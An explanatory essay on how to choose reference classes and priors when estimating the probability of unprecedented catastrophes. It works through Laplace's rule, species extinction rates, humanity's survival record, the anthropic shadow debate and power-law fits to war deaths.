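# The Reference Class Problem for Unprecedented Global Catastrophes

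## What a reference class is, and why unprecedented catastrophes lack an obvious one

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The estimate comes from how often the outcome occurred in that set, which forecasters call the base rate. For example, an insurer can estimate a 19-year-old driver's chance of crashing this year from the share of 19-year-old drivers who crashed last year. But the same driver also owns a small car, lives in a quiet rural district and drives home from a night shift. Each description puts her in a different class with a different crash rate, and the reference class problem is that nothing about her determines which class is the right one.

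The problem is tolerable in motor insurance because each of those classes contains thousands of drivers and plenty of crashes. It becomes acute for disasters that would end humanity or ruin civilisation. No such disaster has happened, so anyone estimating the probability of one must first decide which other events are similar enough to use instead. Candidates include the lifespans of other species, the death tolls of wars and plagues, the record of technologies people once feared, and even failed prophecies of the end of the world.

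### One man, several death rates

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn gave the problem its standard illustration. John Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and someone wants to know whether he will live to sixty-one. Venn observed that every individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Smith belongs to the classes of fifty-year-old men, Englishmen and people with tuberculosis, among others, and examining him more closely only adds more classes.

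Venn invented figures for a variant in which Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. All three figures could be true together, because each describes a different group. Smith's chance of surviving the year is then 98, 90 or 20 per cent, depending on which group we put him in.

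Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes are nested. Narrowing the class from animals to men, and then to men of thirty in one district, leaves fewer cases but ones that resemble Smith more closely, so one keeps narrowing until there are too few for a stable average. He thought the problem was much worse when the classes only partly overlap. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but benefits nine consumptives in ten. A consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go is covered by both tables, which point in opposite directions. Neither table shows how English consumptives fare, and nearly all of them might die there or nearly all recover. Venn admitted that in practice one would go by the state of the man's lungs and ignore his birthplace, but that judgement comes from medicine rather than from either table.

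The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem. In 1949 he wrote that to find the probability of an individual future event "we must first incorporate the event into a suitable reference class", and that the same event fits many classes, which lead to different probabilities. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

Venn pointed out that an insurance office could price Smith's policy from either the table for English people or the one for consumptives and come out right in the long run, as long as its customers kept arriving in the same proportions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, draw a related distinction between estimating one individual probability and estimating many at once, as machine-learning systems do. They argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions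 but cannot solve it for a single individual. An event that can happen to humanity only once is a single case, so an estimator who picks the wrong class for it has no other cases over which the error will average out.

### Whose problem it is

Venn and Reichenbach both held a frequency view of probability, in which the probability of an outcome is how often it occurs in some series of cases. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects nearly all other accounts of probability too, though philosophers have often treated it as a fatal difficulty for the frequency view alone. He began by separating two questions that are usually treated together.

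The metaphysical version of the problem asks whether there is any fact about *the* probability that John Smith dies this year. Hájek answers that the question is incomplete, because probability always relates an outcome to a condition. There is one probability of death given that a man is thirty and another given that he has cancer. The two are compatible, just as a house can be one mile from the station and ten from the sea. On this view, conditional probability is the basic notion, and the metaphysical problem disappears.

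The epistemological version asks which of these conditional probabilities should guide Smith when he decides whether to buy an annuity. Hájek concedes that this question remains. By his distinction, the claim that "the chance of extinction this century is one in a thousand" is incomplete until its author states what the probability is conditional on. Even then, it is still an open question whether that conditional probability is the one to act on.

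His argument takes the rival interpretations of probability in turn. The classical interpretation defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs, so its user must decide how to divide the possibilities into cases. On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, so its user must choose the evidence. Some propensity theories define probability as the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce certain results, and their users must specify which features make two set-ups the same. Even subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, face the problem if they add the sensible requirement that beliefs match known frequencies, because they must then choose which frequencies to match.

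Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem, such as a subjectivism that requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories and objects that they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's conduct. The objection is serious for catastrophes, because one person with perfectly consistent beliefs can put the probability of human extinction this century at one in a billion and another can put it at nine in ten, and consistency alone gives neither a reason to change their estimate.

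Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, grants that the intuitive way to choose a reference class for a question such as his own longevity is to use all the relevant evidence, but adds that it is unclear what counts as relevant without appealing to probabilities. This makes the approach circular for human extinction. Whether the fate of other mammals is relevant to that of humans depends on whether distinctively human features, such as cities and weapons, change the chance of dying out, and that chance is what the estimator is trying to find.

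### A count of zero

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious damage to human wellbeing worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Authors set different thresholds for "serious", so two probabilities with the same label may refer to different events. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that some concern extinction, some concern global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some do not specify a severity.

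By the less demanding thresholds, the great plagues were global catastrophes, but existential catastrophes have no precedent. The classes to which John Smith belongs all contain some deaths and differ only in how many. By contrast, no class drawn from human history contains any existential catastrophes, whether its members are centuries, wars, epidemics or inventions. This frequency of zero is nearly useless for estimating the risk, because a finite record without a catastrophe is compatible with a risk of one in a million and, if the record is short, with a risk of one in ten.

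The absence of human extinctions from the historical record is also partly due to a selection effect. If humanity had died out in the fourteenth century, nobody would now be searching the records for extinctions. Beard and colleagues describe this effect, called the "anthropic shadow", as a reason why some events could be fairly likely yet never appear in any history that people are alive to read. They add that most of the methods they reviewed ignore it.

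The doomsday argument also depends on a reference class, but its class contains observers one might have been, whereas the classes used to estimate a base rate contain past events in which someone can count an outcome. In the doomsday argument, as Neal (2006) describes it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, each person reasons as if drawn at random from all the observers in a class. On that assumption, being roughly the 60 billionth human is more likely if the total will be a few hundred billion than if it will be hundreds of trillions. People disagree about which observers belong in the class, and Neal rejects the argument mainly because its answer depends on that arbitrary choice.

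Because the human record contains no such catastrophe, an estimator must use other kinds of events as a reference class. Many other species have gone extinct, but their extinctions may not be a good guide to ours. Wars and epidemics have happened to humans, but on too small a scale. Feared technologies, false alarms and prophecies are examples of threats to humanity, but the catastrophes people feared never happened.

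An estimator who borrows data from past events also needs a way to use them to estimate the probability of an unprecedented one, and Beard and colleagues describe two common methods. The first assumes that the sizes of disasters follow a fixed mathematical pattern, such as a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. The estimator can then calculate the frequency of enormous disasters from the frequency of small ones. The second treats the unprecedented event as the final step in a series of events that do have precedents, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Martin Hellman did this for nuclear war, using four steps that began with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962.

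Chains of probabilities are sensitive to small differences in judgement. Three links at one in ten each give one in a thousand, but raising each link to one in five gives one in 125. Published estimates can differ by far more. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that research which makes influenza viruses more dangerous will cause a global pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier. Both Fouchier and the Lipsitch team multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape the laboratory, but their results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

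### From a record to a probability

A few formulas turn a record into a number, and the same ones recur whatever class supplies the record.

The simplest assumes a constant yearly rate. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ in every year, humanity gets through a century only by getting through each of its hundred years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}.$$

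A yearly chance of 0.1% becomes 9.5% over a century. Multiplying by a hundred gives 10%, which is close enough when the chances are small. The shortcut is badly wrong for larger chances. It turns a yearly 1% into 100% over a century, when the correct figure is 63%. In the other direction, 10% a century is about 0.105% a year, or one in 950. These conversions assume a constant yearly chance, which is a strong assumption over a period that includes, say, the invention of nuclear weapons.

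The conversion needs a value for $p$, and dividing zero events by the number of years gives zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids that. After $k$ occurrences in $n$ trials, it puts the chance of an occurrence on the next trial at

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Under this rule, a rocket that has flown ten times without a failure has a one in twelve (8.3%) chance of failing on its eleventh flight. The rule is derived by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first flight, then updating on the flight record. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. The philosopher Toby Ord presented the rule in a seminar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a way to construct a prior (a probability held before seeing the evidence) for unprecedented events.

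Laplace's rule works for a finite series of trials as well as an endless one, which matters because humanity has only a limited number of centuries ahead. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts how C. D. Broad worked out the finite case in 1918. If $m$ balls drawn from an urn are all black, and every possible mixture in the urn was equally likely to begin with, the chance that the next ball is black is $(m+1)/(m+2)$. This is the same as Laplace's figure, however many balls the urn holds.

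The starting assumption matters a good deal more. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, gave his name to an alternative that statisticians write as Beta(0.5, 0.5). It puts extra weight on underlying chances close to 0 and close to 1, that is, on things that almost never happen and things that almost always do. The next-trial probability becomes

$$\frac{k+0.5}{n+1},$$

and the rocket's chance of failure drops to 0.5/11, or 4.5%. For any long record without an event the Jeffreys figure is about half of Laplace's. The record cannot settle which is better, since both start from the same zero.

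The two rules do share a weakness, which is that both give a probability of one half when there have been no trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Laplace's rule will typically overestimate the chance of things that have never happened, because it gives an event even odds of occurring at the first step. The essay suggests starting from a lower probability, chosen by common sense or from empirical reference classes. That seems right as statistics, but it brings back the original problem, because someone must choose the reference class that the lower probability comes from.

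Laplace's rule suits a person who knows only the count of past outcomes. He applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but remarked that the chance is far greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

Another problem is that history does not come divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake and want the chance of one in the next decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets 1/3. The other counts ten yearly trials, applies Laplace’s rule year by year, and gets 10/21, or 48%. Finer divisions push the answer towards one half. The seismologists have the same data but, without noticing it, started from different assumptions. Before any observation, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

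The cure is to drop trials altogether and work with a continuous rate $\lambda$, the expected number of events per year. If $\lambda$ is constant, the chance of no event in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Start with a flat prior, on which no rate is favoured over any other, and after $T$ quiet years the distribution over rates has the density $T e^{-\lambda T}$. Averaging the chance of another $t$ quiet years over that distribution gives

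$$P(\text{no event in the next } t \text{ years})=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,T e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+t},$$

so the chance of at least one event in the next $t$ years is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}.$$

For the earthquakes, with $T$ and $t$ both equal to ten, this is one half, the value approached earlier as the trials got shorter. Sevilla and Erdil reach the same formula by letting the length of a trial approach zero. *Survival Times and Probabilities* likewise starts from a constant chance per unit of time, arguing that days and months are arbitrary units and should not affect the result. If the record contains $S$ events in a period fixed beforehand, the chance of none in the next $t$ years becomes $(1+t/T)^{-(S+1)}$.

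An alternative to a flat prior on the rate $\lambda$ is one proportional to $1/\lambda$, which Sevilla and Erdil try first. This prior has the advantage of not depending on the unit of time. But when no events have been recorded, it implies that the event will never happen, so they add one "virtual" event to the count. They acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the formula will give poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a very long wait and the observation period has been short. This warning is quite relevant to existential catastrophes.

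The formula uses no list of similar events, only $T$, the length of the record without the event. It still depends on a reference class, because someone has to choose when the record starts, and that means judging which past years resemble the coming ones. If the record starts 10,000 years ago, around the beginnings of farming, the chance of the unprecedented event in the next century is 100/10,100, or about 1%. If it starts a hundred years ago, on the view that modern technology has made earlier centuries a poor guide, the same formula gives 50%.

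## How long species last, humans included

The fossil record covers far more time than the 10,000 years since farming began. More than 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct. Humans are mammals and, more narrowly, hominins, the group made up of our species and extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals. An estimator can count how often species in either group died out and apply that rate to humans.

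### Mammals and hominins

Biologists express extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). A million species-years can be one species over a million years or a thousand species over a thousand years. At 1 E/MSY, a species has a one in a million chance of dying out in any year, or 0.01% per century.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects extinction rates for mammals that differ by a factor of nearly eighty. The highest, a median from the fossil record, is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), or 0.018% per century. Another fossil estimate, covering mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4 E/MSY. The lowest, from molecular phylogeny, is 0.023 E/MSY, or 0.00023% per century. Biologists using this method build a family tree from the DNA of living species and infer past extinctions from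 the pattern of its branches. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the method has critics.

The lowest figure comes from De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015). In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, their median estimates for land plants and animals range from 0.023 to 0.135 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). They acknowledge a debate about whether evolutionary trees can separate the rate at which species disappear from the rate at which new ones form. So they simulated what happens when the method's assumptions fail, and found that overestimates from some trees partly offset underestimates from others. They concluded that the typical rate may be closer to 0.1 E/MSY than to the earlier benchmark of 1 E/MSY.

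Venn advised narrowing the reference class for as long as enough cases remain. For humans, that leads to the hominins, of which only about fifteen species have usable fossil dates. In *Temporal ranges and ancestry in the hominin fossil record*, Robinson, Campbell and colleagues (2018) measured the time between the oldest and youngest known fossils of each species. They got a mean of 620,000 years, or 970,000 when they allowed for dating errors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mistakenly quote these figures as medians and describe the larger one as a correction for sampling bias. If the risk of extinction is constant, a mean of 620,000 years implies a 1 in 620,000 chance of extinction each year.

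| Reference class | Extinctions per million species-years | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, highest fossil median | 1.8 | 0.018% |
| Hominins, average span 620,000 years | 1.6 | 0.016% |
| Hominins, average span 970,000 years | 1.0 | 0.010% |
| Mammals of the past 66 million years, fossils | 0.4 | 0.004% |
| Primates, molecular phylogeny | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.002% to 0.004% |
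| Mammals, molecular phylogeny | 0.023 | 0.00023% |

All of these are small. Even the highest gives humanity about a 1 in 5,500 chance of dying out in the next hundred years.

The average lifespan of hominin species depends on how the species are counted. Robinson and colleagues get 430,000 years if they include species found at only one site, and 500,000 if they exclude those species and *Homo sapiens*, which is not extinct. The average rises to 620,000 only when they also merge species that many researchers regard as one. They think even the longer figures are probably too short, because hominin fossils are rare and the oldest and youngest finds seldom mark a species' true beginning and end. At East African sites such as Hadar and Laetoli, hominins make up less than 2% of the mammal fossils. In most studies, the average lifespan for mammal species in general is two to four million years.

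Humans may also be atypical mammals. Species with large ranges, large populations and varied diets tend to have a lower risk of extinction, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that the human extinction rate could therefore be below the typical mammalian rate. They add that long generations and large bodies, which humans also have, are sometimes associated with a higher risk. They do not estimate the combined effect of these opposing traits, so the mammalian rate cannot be adjusted precisely for humans.

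A more serious problem is that the fossil rates are based on mammal species that went extinct before there were cities or weapons, mostly because of changing environments and competition with other species, so they contain no information about nuclear war. The hominin class is not purely natural either, because our own lineage probably drove some of those species to extinction.

### What counts as extinct

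A fossil species can end without any population dying out. In anagenesis, a whole species changes gradually until palaeontologists give the later fossils a new name. In budding, one population, usually an isolated one, becomes a new species while the rest of the parent species continues unchanged and may die out later in the ordinary sense.

Robinson and colleagues think budding is common among mammals, including hominins. The standard hominin example of anagenesis is *Australopithecus anamensis*, which many researchers think turned into *Australopithecus afarensis*, Lucy's species. The hominin average includes the 300,000-year span of *anamensis*. If the standard account is right, converting that average into an extinction rate counts a change of name as an extinction. It would not be a catastrophe if our own descendants became different enough to be given another name either, so the fossil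 rates are somewhat too high for estimating the risk of one.

Neanderthals are a harder case because they could reasonably be assigned a lifespan of either 90,000 years or about six times that. The fossils in the hominin average date from 130,000 to 40,000 years ago, but genetic evidence puts the split between their ancestors and ours at roughly 588,000 years ago. Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and many living people carry some of their DNA. Someone estimating the risk of human extinction should probably still count them as extinct, since no Neanderthal population survives.

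### Humanity's own survival

Estimating extinction risk from humanity's own history avoids having to decide which other species are similar enough to us. It also accounts for hazards that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors had to survive those too. Adding up separate risks from asteroids, eruptions and so on misses any hazard that is not on the list.

To use this record, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly extinction rate $\mu$, which fits the fossil histories of many groups fairly well. As with the earthquakes, the chance of getting through $t$ years is then

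$$e^{-\mu t}.$$

This is the likelihood of $\mu$, meaning the probability of the observed survival if $\mu$ were the true rate. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so the paper takes $t$ as 200,000 years. Its baseline rate is one in 100 million per year, at which survival for that long is nearly certain.

The paper bounds the natural extinction rate $\mu$ by calculating how high it must be to make survival very unlikely. Survival is a tenth as likely as at the baseline when $e^{-\mu t}=0.1$, so $\mu = 2.3/t$, or 1 in 87,000 a year. It is a millionth as likely when $\mu = 13.8/t$, or 1 in 14,000 a year. The paper therefore concludes that the natural rate is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or about 0.11% and 0.7% per century.

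Turning these likelihoods into probabilities requires a prior. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) points out that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates might still believe in a rate above the bound after accounting for the record. The words "likely" and "almost certain" are exactly right for someone who starts with a flat prior on $\mu$. After 200,000 years of survival, that person assigns a 10% chance to rates above 1 in 87,000 per year and a one in a million chance to rates above 1 in 14,000 per year.

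The bound also depends on when humanity began. A Moroccan fossil that may belong to our species is about 315,000 years old, and counting from then lowers the likely maximum to 1 in 137,000 a year. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

This last figure is less reliable than the others. Several species of *Homo* were alive at once for much of those two million years, and the genus survived as long as any one of them did, but only one species is left now. The bound of 1 in 870,000 is also lower than the risk of 1 in 620,000 implied by the shorter hominin average, which suggests that the bound describes a genus better than a species.

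The bounds based on our own species fit the other evidence better. The highest mammalian rate, 1.8 E/MSY, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, well below 1 in 87,000. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

Large volcanic eruptions look like an exception, since one recent estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years. It seems more plausible that such eruptions rarely threaten the whole species than that the likely bound is wrong. The largest eruption of the past two million years occurred 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that human communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

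### Whether the long record could be luck

The anthropic shadow, the selection effect by which only survivors can examine the past, may distort this record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that it makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose a giant eruption has probability $P$ of happening in each period and humanity has probability $Q$ of surviving one. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption in a given period is

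$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If $P$ is one half and $Q$ is one tenth, this comes to one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is then 5.5 times the frequency survivors would expect to find in their records. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that past frequencies are no guide to the probability of an event that nobody could survive. If that is right, 200,000 years of survival is very weak evidence.

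Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the effect on their bound. They assumed that a species must reach "observerhood", roughly the ability to date fossils and study its own record, before its members can ask how long it has survived. They then recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate, counting only histories in which humanity lasts long enough to reach observerhood. The result depends on how long that takes, so they tried four models.

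The simplest has observerhood arrive in a single lucky step, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, with a constant chance $\theta$ per year. The likelihood becomes

$$\frac{\theta+\mu}{\theta}\,e^{-\mu t}-\frac{\mu}{\theta}\,e^{-(\mu+\theta)t}.$$

If observers tend to arrive quickly, this is nearly equal to $e^{-\mu t}$. If they tend to arrive very slowly, it approaches $(1+\mu t)e^{-\mu t}$, which is larger but still falls rapidly as the extinction rate rises. Even in that limit, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

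A high extinction rate leaves little time for slow developments. Suppose species like ours last only 1,000 years on average, and the lucky step needed to produce observers takes a million years on average. Nearly all such species would die out before producing observers. The few exceptions would typically have taken the step after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a survival record of about that length. Scientists who find a record of 200,000 years still have strong evidence against a high rate.

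Two other models make the timing less random. In one, the step becomes more likely over time, as it might if growing populations spread ideas faster. The other requires several steps in order, such as tools, then language, then writing. With two or three steps, or a moderate rise in likelihood, early observers are still possible, and the bound weakens further but holds. With many steps or a very steep rise, almost all species that become observers take about the same time to do so.

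In the fourth model, that time is fixed at exactly $\tau$ years. Every species with observers has then survived at least $\tau$ years, and the likelihood becomes

$$e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}.$$

Only the years after $\tau$ provide evidence about extinction risk. If $\tau$ is 195,000, the usable record is only 5,000 years long, and an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year has a likelihood of 0.61, which is too high to rule that risk out.

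Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that observerhood takes a fixed or nearly fixed time. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years is less than one in 200 million. They argue that anyone who takes so small a chance seriously should also allow for a similarly small chance that observers arrive very early, which is enough to preserve the bound. In the model with several steps, a record as long as ours would be typical at a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year only if there were sixteen steps. The chance of reaching observerhood within the first 100,000 years would then be below 0.02%.

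They also point to art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is decent evidence that the timing of human development was not fixed, but only indirect evidence about observerhood, because the people who made these things did not date fossils.

Thomas argues that the correction was a mistake and the original bound stands. We know that humanity has survived for $t$ years and produced observers capable of studying its past at some point in that time. The probability of both is $e^{-\mu t}$ multiplied by the probability of producing observers within $t$ years, given survival. For natural hazards, this conditional probability does not depend on the extinction rate, so it multiplies the likelihood of every rate by the same amount and cancels when we compare them. This is true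 even if observers always take exactly 200,000 years to appear. The four models are wrong because they treat the arrival of observers as given, when a species that needed 200,000 years to produce them also had to avoid extinction for that long.

The same error explains the factor of 5.5. A hypothetical record might cover 22 periods and contain two eruptions, both of which humanity survived. If the true chance of an eruption in each period is one half, survivors should expect to see a frequency of one in eleven. But this record would be about 5,000 times more probable if the true chance were one in eleven, because a chance of one half would almost certainly have produced far more than two eruptions. The odds of surviving each eruption do not affect the comparison, since the record contains the same two eruptions on either hypothesis. Thomas concludes that the observed frequency is a fair guide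 to the true one.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can appeal to the example of a fishing net with six-inch holes. If Sarah casts the net and catches only large fish, she learns very little about whether the pond contains small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on how she got the net. If someone designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the fact that humans are still here to search the record is evidence that fatal events are rare.

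To test this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on humanity's survival. She would treat our long survival as evidence of low risk. A human historian knows the same facts, and also knows that she is the human rather than the Martian, but Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate. He admits that philosophers disagree about how to reason from facts such as "I exist", a dispute that also affects the doomsday argument. An earlier forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also opposed correcting for the effect, though its author said they were extremely uncertain.

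Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute makes little difference to what we can infer from the survival record unless observers take many steps or a nearly fixed time to emerge. With one slow step, the correction he rejects loosens the likely bound by less than a factor of two, and with two or three slow steps, by less than a factor of three.

### Two clocks

Under a flat prior on the rate, a record of $T$ years without a catastrophe puts the risk for the next $t$ years at $t/(T+t)$. With 200,000 years of survival, the risk of extinction in the next century is

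$$\frac{100}{200{,}100}\approx 0.05\%.$$

Now start the clock in 1945, when the first nuclear weapons exploded. As of 2026 humanity has survived 81 years of the nuclear age, and the same formula gives

$$\frac{100}{181}\approx 55\%.$$

The second answer is about 1,100 times the first. Both come from the same formula and prior, with zero catastrophes observed. They differ only in which past years we take to resemble the next hundred.

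The risk estimate also depends on the prior. A prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, the counterpart of the Jeffreys prior for a continuous rate, gives more weight to low rates than the flat prior does. With this prior, the chance of surviving the next $t$ years becomes $\sqrt{T/(T+t)}$, so the risk for the next century drops to about 0.025% on the long clock and 33% on the short one. A third prior gives equal weight to each tenfold band of yearly rates, from one in a million up to one.

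| Prior on the yearly rate | 200,000-year record | Record since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.05% | 55% |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mu}$ | 0.025% | 33% |
| Equal weight to each tenfold band | 0.03% | 9% |

The choice of prior changes the probability in relative terms on both clocks. But all three priors give probabilities well under a tenth of one per cent on the long clock, while on the short clock the results range from unlikely to more likely than not.

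This happens because 81 years is too short to rule out much. If someone starts out thinking that yearly risks of one in a thousand and one in a million are equally probable, surviving 81 years should barely change their view, since the probability of surviving that long is 92% at the higher risk and nearly 100% at the lower. Surviving 200,000 years at the higher risk would be almost impossible. Applying the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues to the period since 1945 gives a likely bound on the yearly risk of 1 in 35, which would still permit a 94% chance of catastrophe within a century. Most of the 55% therefore comes from the flat prior, which gives nine times as much weight to yearly rates between 1% and 10% as to rates below 1%.

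Humanity's 200,000-year record of survival is too short to distinguish between the highest and lowest mammalian extinction rates, because humanity would have had a 70% chance of lasting that long at 1.8 E/MSY and a 99.5% chance at 0.023. That is why the flat prior's 0.05% is higher than any of the figures from other species. An estimator who trusts the fossil rates has good reason to use a figure below 0.05%.

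The long record also provides almost no evidence about recent changes in risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that their calculation still works if the extinction rate varies, but it then limits only the average over the whole period. Suppose the yearly risk jumped to 1% in 1945 and has stayed there, which is high enough to make extinction more likely than not within a century. Spread over 200,000 years, those 81 years raise the average yearly risk by about 1 in 250,000, which is well within the bound of 1 in 87,000.

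For this reason they apply their bound only to risks that have stayed the same or declined since our ancestors faced them. This excludes nuclear weapons and human-caused climate change. Some apparently natural risks are harder to classify, because modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

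The bound is still useful in such cases because it shows how much modern conditions would have to raise the risk for a higher estimate to be true. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must believe that modern life has multiplied the old risk at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold if the bound from the genus *Homo* is right.

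In an interview quoted in Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020), Toby Ord, a co-author of the bound, says that asteroids might seem a very plausible way for humanity to die out until one considers that it has lasted 2,000 centuries without being wiped out by one. Newer hazards have no comparable record to lower people's first impression of the risk, so they may look worse than asteroids only because nobody has had time to revise the estimates downwards.

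Dickens does not find this explanation compelling. He argues that today's technology and globalisation are unprecedented, so most of human history is not a useful reference class. This is a good reason to reject the 200,000-year clock for nuclear weapons, but it does not make the 1945 clock informative. A technology that nobody has built yet has no record, so $T$ is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance of catastrophe over any future period, even a single day.

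## Wars, epidemics and other past disasters

No recorded war or epidemic has come close to killing everyone, but there have been enough of them, and they have varied enough in size, to show how quickly disasters become rarer as the death toll rises. Researchers can fit a curve to the known death tolls and extend it to estimate the probability of a disaster larger than any in the data.

### Extending the curve

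The usual choice is a power law. Above some minimum size $x_{\min}$, the share of disasters that kill at least $x$ people is

$$P(X\ge x)=\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-k}.$$

The exponent $k$ sets how fast the curve falls. If $k$ is 1, disasters at least ten times as deadly are ten times rarer. If $k$ is 0.5, they are only about three times rarer, because frequency falls with the square root of size. Many papers quote a different exponent, $\alpha$, which describes the frequency of disasters of almost exactly a given size. $\alpha$ is one larger than $k$, so an $\alpha$ of 1.5 and a $k$ of 0.5 describe the same distribution.

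An example with invented figures shows how much the estimate depends on $k$. Suppose disasters that kill at least a million people happen ten times a century. Eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, is 8,000 times as many. If $k$ is 0.5, the expected number of disasters that large per century is $10/\sqrt{8000}$, or about 0.11, which is about one every 900 years. If $k$ is 1, the expected number is $10/8000$, or 0.00125, which is one every 80,000 years.

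A century of records would provide little evidence about which exponent is right. The expected number of disasters with at least ten million deaths is about three if $k$ is 0.5 and one if $k$ is 1, and either exponent could easily produce either count by chance.

The type of curve matters even more than the exponent. Beard and colleagues cite Bagus's estimate for influenza pandemics, which uses an exponential curve. An exponential makes events rarer by the same factor each time the death toll rises by a fixed number, whereas a power law does so each time the toll rises tenfold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten pandemics a century kill at least a million people and one kills at least ten million. A power law through those two points implies a pandemic with at least 50 million deaths every 500 years on average, while an exponential through the same points implies one every three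 million years or so. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million people. An exponential that falls more slowly could fit 1918, but it would still make eight billion deaths practically impossible.

### Two centuries of wars

Researchers have studied the sizes of wars more closely than those of most other disasters. In the 1940s, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law and that new wars break out at a constant average rate. Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War.

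A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with $k$ at about 0.53. A new war of any size began every 1.91 years on average. Clauset calculates that, if neither pattern changes, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. Nautilus magazine reports that he used the same reasoning to estimate a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths.

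Extending Clauset's curve to eight billion deaths gives a chance of about 1.7% per century, nearly a hundred times the highest extinction rate for mammals. His exponent has a margin of error of ±0.07, which gives a range of about 0.7% to 4.5%. Other published exponents fall well outside that margin. In *How bad could a war get*, Stephen Clare and Rani Martin found seven works that fit a power law to battle deaths, with $k$ between 0.35 and 0.74. With Clauset's other figures held fixed, the ends of that range give about 19% and 0.1% per century.

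Clare had earlier used a fit by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the chance of one that deadly by 2100 is about 1.2%.

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the wars of the 1820s and those of the next century belong to one class. Large wars, which Clauset defines as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average until 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. This decline could be due to chance, since 62% of the histories he simulated with constant rates contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance.

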